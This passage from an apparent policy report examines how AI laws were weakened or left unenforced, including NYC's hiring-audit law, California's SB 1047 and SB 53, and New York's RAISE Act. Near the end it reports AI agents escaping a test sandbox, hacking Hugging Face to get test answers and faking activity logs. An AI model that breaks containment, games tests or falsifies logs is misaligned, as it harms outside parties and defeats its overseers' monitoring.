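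Officials can learn little from the polls about what to put in a law. "Independent safety standards" could mean government staff testing each model before release, or a certificate from an auditor whom the company picks and pays. The 86% who support such standards might accept either. The question also left out the arguments that an industry campaign would make. In Gilens and colleagues' survey, hearing the other side lowered support for prevention by eight points on a hundred-point scale, and an advertising campaign might lower support for an AI rule by more or less than that.

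### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people prefer AI rules that work to rules that sound tough. The closest is the dam question, which varied only the price.

A direct test could use two invented bills. The AI Crackdown Act would ban dangerous AI models and fine offenders up to $1 billion, but each company would decide for itself whether its model was dangerous. The Model Testing Procedures Act would require government staff to test every new model and allow them to delay its release. To separate the effect of the name from that of the contents, the researchers should also test each bill under the other's name, which gives four versions. Each respondent would read one version, learn that an incumbent had sponsored it and raised taxes to pay for it, and say how likely they were to vote for that incumbent.

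The researchers would also vary how much they tell people about the bill. One group would see only its name and a one-line summary, as in a headline. A second would read the main provisions, and a third would read those provisions and an independent office's estimate of how far the bill would reduce the risk. The experiment would need about 9,000 people, 3,000 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either the name or the contents.

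If the name matters most in the headline group but the contents matter most once people see the estimate, voters would want protection but be unable to recognise it, and publishing independent assessments of bills would help. If the tough name still mattered most to people who had seen the estimate, better information would not be enough, and officials who choose performative measures would be giving voters what they want. If the contents already mattered most to people who had read only the provisions, voters would be able to tell good rules from bad ones, and lobbying or low salience would have to explain weak laws.

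Nobody knows how much a real AI rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the researchers would have to invent the estimate they give respondents. In a real campaign, the sponsors of the weak bill would produce an estimate too. Another version of the experiment could give respondents one estimate from the bill's sponsor and one from an independent office, to see which they believe.

Researchers could interview the same people again a month later, without reminding them of the bill, to see whether it still affected their vote. They could also ask state legislators to predict the public's answers. If legislators expected voters to prefer the tough name and voters did not, some performative laws would come from the same kind of mistake that Anderson and colleagues found in disaster policy.

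## Field audits of New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet independent standards. New York City has had a narrow law of that kind, Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants, and three groups of investigators have checked how it works. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), describe New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

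New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use a hiring algorithm only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the algorithm and what the algorithm will assess. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

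The audit consists mostly of calculating ratios. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's rules include a sample audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

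As Wright and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the law, applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, and employers who feared losing applicants or attracting federal investigators would buy fairer software or none. At least one news outlet went further, reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). City officials still get some credit for having been first. In September 2026 the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* described the law as a first-in-the-nation effort against hiring discrimination.

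### How the rules narrowed the law

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, then had to write detailed rules. According to 4As' *NYC delays enforcement of its law*, DCWP postponed enforcement from January to April 2023, citing the volume of comments. It later postponed enforcement again, to July.

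The Council wrote the law to cover any tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by combining a software score, a recruiter's reading of the CV and a writing test. If the score counts for 34% and the others for 33% each, the law applies. If the employer moves one point from the score to the CV, the law no longer applies, although almost the same people get interviews.

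During the drafting, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed definition was narrower than the Council had intended. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on the public comments which concluded that industry lobbying shaped the definition, a result Wilson's scheme would predict.

The department also weakened the notice to applicants. The Council had wanted the notice to let candidates request an alternative selection process. Under the rules, employers don't have to provide an alternative process, and they may post a general notice on their careers page instead of writing to each applicant. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich (2023) complained that the rule-making had dealt almost entirely with the audit rather than these notices.

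Other changes made the rules stricter. The final version broadened the definition of machine learning and required auditors to report how many applicants they had left out because their sex or race was unknown. It also barred auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still hires the auditor. Researchers have measured the effects of this arrangement in other industries.

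### Why silence from employers proves little

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

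These figures are rough. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which raises the rate. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent by email. Counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. By mid-September 2023 Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found five companies' results, while Wright and colleagues had found 14 employers' reports within a month of the law taking effect.

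Even a perfect search would not have produced a compliance rate. If 5 of every 100 employers used covered software and all five published their audits, an investigator reading websites would count 5%. The count would be the same if 60 used it and only five published. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so one that publishes nothing may use no such software, may have judged its software exempt, may be waiting for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is violating the law.

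The researchers asked employers to correct any mistakes, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and many may have been right under the narrowed definition. One company said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had kept them out of its New York recruitment because of the law.

An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. The maximum penalty for using one tool unlawfully every day for a year is 365 × $1,500, or $547,500. If the chance of paying that is 1%, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.6, however, helps anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. If it raises the chance of a $2 million settlement by even one percentage point, the expected cost is $20,000. The two probabilities and the settlement are invented, but some employers do seem to reason this way. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients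 had paid for audits of covered software and then declined to post them.

Complaints from applicants cannot fill the gap, because most applicants learn that an algorithm has assessed them only if the employer tells them. An employer that breaks the law by skipping the notice also removes the main way anyone would find out. The city depends on similar self-reporting to learn which AI tools its own agencies use, according to City & State New York (2026).

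### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but the two findings are closer than they look because a full audit reports 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had the 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8 that the earlier sample suggests, about 42% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Some groups are also so small that one or two applicants can move their ratio across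 0.8. The 53% therefore doesn't show that half of the software discriminates. The share of all audits with a ratio below 0.8 could also be higher than 53%, if employers with the worst results kept them private.

Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. In the first sample audit in the city's rules, for example, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants, but the software also assessed 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if none advanced, to 1.27, if all did.

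Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it assigns every applicant whose group is unknown to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits showed nothing about how the software treats people. Employers with too few real applicants are allowed to use test data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor had given imaginary applicants random scores. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the software stays in use. The other employers may have stopped using the software, but outsiders cannot check.

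### One breach or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring algorithms, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

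The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. No tribunal has confirmed these violations, and several could belong to one company. But the gap is striking, because both teams were checking public documents. The 32 companies were among the employers that had done most to comply, and neither review could cover the far larger number that had published nothing.

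Both accounts come from firms with a commercial interest in the law. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducts audits under Local Law 144 and gains if employers fear enforcement. But their figures agree, and the city disputed little of the detail in its reply. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train staff, take technical advice and ask for demonstrations of the software.

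The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 breaches the Comptroller had found. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Three in four test complaints were misrouted, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence for that claim.

### Did the law protect applicants?

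On the four-question test, Local Law 144 does best on changing behaviour. It led to 116 public audits where there had been almost none. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the software even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on whether the human recruiters who screened them instead were more or less biased than the software, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

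Outsiders cannot verify compliance because they do not know how a company weighs a score. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions, and the Comptroller, who had access to the department's records, found that such actions were rare and poorly documented.

The law only partly addresses how the harm occurs. Its audit measures unequal selection rates, which are a sign of discrimination. But the law covers race and sex, not age or disability, and an employer that publishes a bad ratio doesn't have to fix anything. The law also binds the employer, which usually leases the software, rather than the vendor, which built it and could change it.

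The law gave researchers their first sizeable set of data on commercial hiring software and created a market for auditors, and the flaws in the audits have taught later legislators a good deal. A defender could reasonably call it a first step. For applicants, though, the law has been largely for show. Nobody can tell whether hiring in New York has become fairer, and Wright and colleagues blame the law's design for that.

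### Incapacity or incentive

The department's explanation is a lack of capacity. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the de Blasio administration had provided no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the department's approach as "education-first". Her account is credible. The Council gave a novel statistical law to a consumer agency, although the city has a Commission on Human Rights that enforces its discrimination laws.

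The department could easily have avoided some of the failures. It had a written workbook for investigations and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but the Comptroller found that it had used neither to judge the 32 companies. By the time Mayuga testified, a different mayor had been in office for more than three years and could have asked for the missing money. Nothing published shows that anybody told staff to go easy on employers. The pattern fits ordinary neglect of a task that few voters would ask about, which is also an incentive problem, though a less dramatic one than lobbying.

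The year 2026 offers a partial test because the city changed the law's enforcer but not the law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described his tougher approach in April. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

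The department's best-known results so far concern pay and fees. It recovered $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, a record according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). The new division helped with that case and will use its analysts to strengthen wage and hour enforcement, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Putting wages first is defensible because the harm is certain and the sums are large. Healy and Malhotra's results also suggest that an elected mayor would prefer this choice, since the money goes to workers personally.

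In February 2026 the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in a single week as part of a campaign against illegal fees (DCWP, 2026). At little cost, it could send a similar letter asking each agency whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the scores. Whether it does so would show whether it means to enforce Local Law 144, which also covers employment agencies. Wright and colleagues found no audit from any of them. In their answers, many would either claim an exemption that officials could check or admit a breach.

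### From hiring software to frontier models

The worst flaw in Local Law 144 matters less for frontier AI. Thousands of employers might use hiring software, and nobody has a list of those that do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they announce their releases. If one published no safety framework, journalists and rivals would notice within days. A computing-power threshold is also harder to dodge than a test of which criterion an employer weighs most, although companies still count their own computing use. State frontier laws regulate the developer directly, rather than a customer that cannot inspect the product.

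Discrimination in hiring is common enough to measure, and anyone with the data can calculate an impact ratio in a few minutes. Yet auditors produced figures that researchers could not interpret, mostly because of choices about which applicants to include. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon has far more choices to make, such as which questions to ask, how hard to press when the model refuses, and what counts as dangerous help. A published summary of such a test could therefore conceal more than a hiring audit does, even if its author meant to be honest.

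New York's experience also suggests that enforcement depends on who checks compliance. A frontier AI regulator that reviewed documents the way the city department did could receive everything the law required and still find one problem where a more careful reader would find 17.

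## What frontier AI laws lost between proposal and enactment

California's legislators weakened their frontier AI law before passing it, whereas New York City officials narrowed the hiring-algorithm law after the council passed it. Committee staff described the California bill at each stage, so readers can compare the author's first proposal with the law the governor signed.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the law. His first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised it, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical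 harm. A new state board would have set the auditing standards and updated the thresholds.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

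SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold as the bill he vetoed and puts most of its duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so his worry about smaller developers applies to it at least as strongly. His demand for evidence explains his choice better, since SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as calling it a bill that "does a little, not enough".

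### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's second bill also shrank in the legislature. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as it stood before and after its September 2025 amendments. It draws on the Assembly committee's analyses and on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
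| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Dangerous models | No release or use if the risk is unreasonable | Release allowed if the developer publishes its reasons | Release allowed with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Audits | Regular outside audits | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
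| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same deadlines, fewer kinds of incident |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by the ban on use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

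The definition of a reportable incident changed in ways few voters would notice. According to the committee's July analysis, the earlier text covered any theft of a model's weights, but the signed law covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the July text would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days. The signed law lets the developer wait until somebody uses the stolen model to injure a person, when the warning is much less useful.

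The fines became smaller and applied to different conduct. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have owed $100 million if the model killed people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and $300 million for a repeat. SB 53 sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow one's own framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. One advantage of the smaller fine is that the attorney general can seek it before anyone is hurt.

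SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages after a disaster. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes an honest framework, follows it and reports on time has met its obligations, even if its model then causes thousands of deaths. Victims could still sue under ordinary law.

Removing the audits made little immediate difference, because they were not due to start until 2030. Some of the other changes made the bill stricter. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The signed text requires developers to comply with their frameworks as well as write, implement and publish them, and most of the law's force comes from that duty to comply.

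### Who wanted the cuts

The committee had passed the stricter version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, so its members were not the obstacle. Its staff wrote that the September amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns, but did not attribute each cut to a particular lobbyist. The amendments were also published only days before the hearing, so the public record shows who lobbied for changes but not who secured each one.

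In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for the changes but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, wanted 60 days to correct mistakes, and called quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary. They also complained that the revenue threshold left out small developers with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. That complaint suited groups that wanted a weaker law, but it was sound, and the governor's expert group had made it too. Two other business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

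Newsom had more power over the bill than any lobbyist because he had already vetoed an earlier one. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked with the governor to write a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". A legislator who expects a veto gives up clauses in advance, and those concessions don't appear in any roll call. The companies needed to persuade only Newsom, who had shown that he would listen.

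Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators in a letter that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. By the definition in the first section, a rule like that adds no protection. But Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If that is right, SB 53 protects people by preventing those cuts, and the test is whether companies made them anyway.

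### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, Alex Bores's bill, followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). It carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft also required regular outside audits.

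When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, it no longer included the ban on dangerous releases, the audit requirement or the whistleblower protections, and it had adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. According to Hochul's announcement, the maximum fine is $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and gained an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the audit requirement disappeared "quietly" after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

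By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though it copies most of its definitions from California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate such audits, which start in January 2027. The act also removes the power of Illinois towns and cities to regulate AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

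The audit duty survived even though much of the technology industry, not including Anthropic and OpenAI, lobbied hard against the bill. This fits the point that a united industry is harder to beat than a divided one, though the Stern Center's account does not show that the two companies' absence decided the outcome. The Illinois audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

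The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has become more sympathetic to frontier AI laws. One of its early commentaries objected to the RAISE Act, arguing that the real danger of new weapons lies in access to ingredients, not in AI systems. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) called mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A year of events may explain the change, or the laws may have become more acceptable once they lost their strongest provisions.

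### Did only the weak bills pass?

CSIS compared six state bills and concluded that the most heavily regulatory ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. But only one of the six, SB 1047, had been defeated. Michigan's strict bill and Massachusetts's light one were still pending.

The pattern is much clearer for individual provisions. None of the later bills revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Two states dropped audits and one kept them. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", with other bills moving towards its final text as the benchmark.

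If CSIS is right that these laws copy industry practice, their value depends on how good that practice is. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%, and the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Both groups want stronger rules, and their scoring involves judgement. Still, if companies' frameworks are weak, a law that binds companies to them legally guarantees the public only weak protection.

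### Europe's postponement

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. It puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of its losses came after enactment.

The Act says little about how developers of the largest models should meet their duties, so a voluntary code of practice sets out the details. An early dispute was over whether the code should require outsiders to test the models. Companies objected that this requirement went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting on technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS reports that the final code requires outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if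 the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

The larger retreat concerned timing. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months, and the rules for AI built into products such as machinery, due in August 2027, by up to 12 months. It left the duties on the largest models in place.

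The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. That is a respectable reason, since nobody can follow a standard that doesn't exist, and it points to a lack of capacity rather than cynicism. But the companies also wanted the delay, and Wilson's scheme classifies any such delay as client politics. A second postponement after the standards are finished would be much harder to excuse.

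### SB 53's first year: enforceable promises

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Critics say it only makes companies disclose their intentions. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Defenders answer that companies are now legally obliged to keep the promises they publish.

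The first dispute came within six weeks. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework, which required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's reply that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

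Before SB 53, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. Now it could allege that the company had broken the law. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests that decided whether it applied. A law that makes companies' promises binding also gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are easier to keep. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

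Companies can also weaken their own safety frameworks. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard that would delay a new model by a month and cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. Releasing the model without the safeguard risks a fine of $1 million, or a few million if the state counts several violations. Rewriting the framework takes some lawyers' time, because SB 53 requires only that the developer publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does have to make the change publicly, and some companies will care about the embarrassment.

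Embarrassment did not stop companies from backing out of some safety commitments. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. Some of those changes may predate SB 53, but they still count against the hope that the law would hold companies to their voluntary commitments.

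### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and tried to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

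A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how that could be. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from injury to catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to satisfy.

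Legislators added that condition after July 2025. The July text also covered any loss of control that damaged property, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack within 15 days. Technical amendments that drew almost no public attention thus exempted the most serious AI incident of the law's first year from that requirement.

The state may also have reached its view too soon. The hearing took place before METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published their investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. It is still debatable whether this raised the risk of catastrophe, but the findings strengthened the case for a report, which the state had already dismissed.

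The state would have learned little even from a reported hack, because a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The public would have seen none of this, since the reports are exempt from public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also voluntarily gave the outside investigators access and set the terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards or response had been adequate. A regulator with a right of access would not have had to accept those limits.

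Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those either. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### Whistleblowers and the attorney general

The defenders' claim about whistleblowers is the hardest of their claims to check, because reports to the attorney general are also confidential. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It does not cover an engineer in another department who finds that the company left a bad test result out of its public report, or a contractor hired to run the test. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for these exclusions.

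California already protects employees who report a violation of any law, as the trade groups pointed out when they called the new whistleblower clause unnecessary. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, the older protection should now cover an employee who reports such a breach. Contractors, who do a lot of the testing, gain much less.

Enforcement has been more vigorous in California than in New York City. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and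 endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

Not all of this can be credited to SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a claim based on an old legal idea that the state could have used without any AI law. The accusation of deceptive safety claims is closer to SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the state wins mainly on nuisance, that would support Dickinson's view that general law can handle AI. If it wins by comparing OpenAI's published statements with its conduct, SB 53's defenders will have their best example.

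OpenAI's conduct did change in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that when its next model, Astra, reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, the company paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. By then, ignoring its own threshold might have been illegal under SB 53. But OpenAI had also just suffered a humiliating breakout, and a sensible company would have paused even without the law.

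### First step or substitute

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, makes the most careful case for the law as a beginning. It calls the law a "critical first step" that lets officials collect evidence about AI before they write stricter rules, but concedes that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 follows and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the state office that receives the reports. The team therefore has unusual knowledge of the law and some reason to think well of it.

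The evidence argument has held up poorly so far. Officials learned about AI in 2026 mostly from companies' voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and the victim of the hack. The law helped mainly because the cases it did not cover showed where it was too narrow.

The political argument has held up better. On Edelman's account, a weak law satisfies people and they stop pressing, but here they kept pressing. Illinois enacted its audit requirement ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so the breach cannot explain it. In September 2026 California itself adopted laws on independent AI audits. The governor's office says they set the first such standards in the nation (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Even OpenAI, whose leaders had fought SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen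 the AI law it once fought*).

But New York's experience points towards substitution. Its legislature passed a stronger bill than California's, and the signed version was weakened to roughly California's level. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers modelled their bill on the other two "at the urging of industry lobbyists" who wanted a de facto national standard. Companies have a legitimate interest in following one set of rules instead of fifty, but they also have an interest in making that set the weakest acceptable one. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its critique because it feared Congress would adopt SB 53 nationwide.

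A weak law can be a first step and still be a loss if the alternative was a stronger law sooner. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. He was running for Congress when he said so, but the bill's ban on using dangerous models and its outside audits would at least have applied to systems OpenAI had not released. Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breakout, and it might have run into lawsuits or left an inexperienced new board struggling to write standards.

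Wiener's reaction to the hack was surprisingly mild. In early September he, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech, the legislators behind three states' frontier laws, called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. The pact would be another voluntary promise. In Illinois, the first auditors will start work in 2027. They will check each developer against a framework that the developer wrote and, if Illinois follows California on this point, can revise before the audit.

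## Government pledges, orders and interventions on AI

Presidents and ministers can act on AI without new legislation by collecting promises from companies, giving orders to their own agencies, or using powers granted by older laws. They can take these measures quickly, but a later government can abandon them just as quickly.

### The 2023 White House commitments

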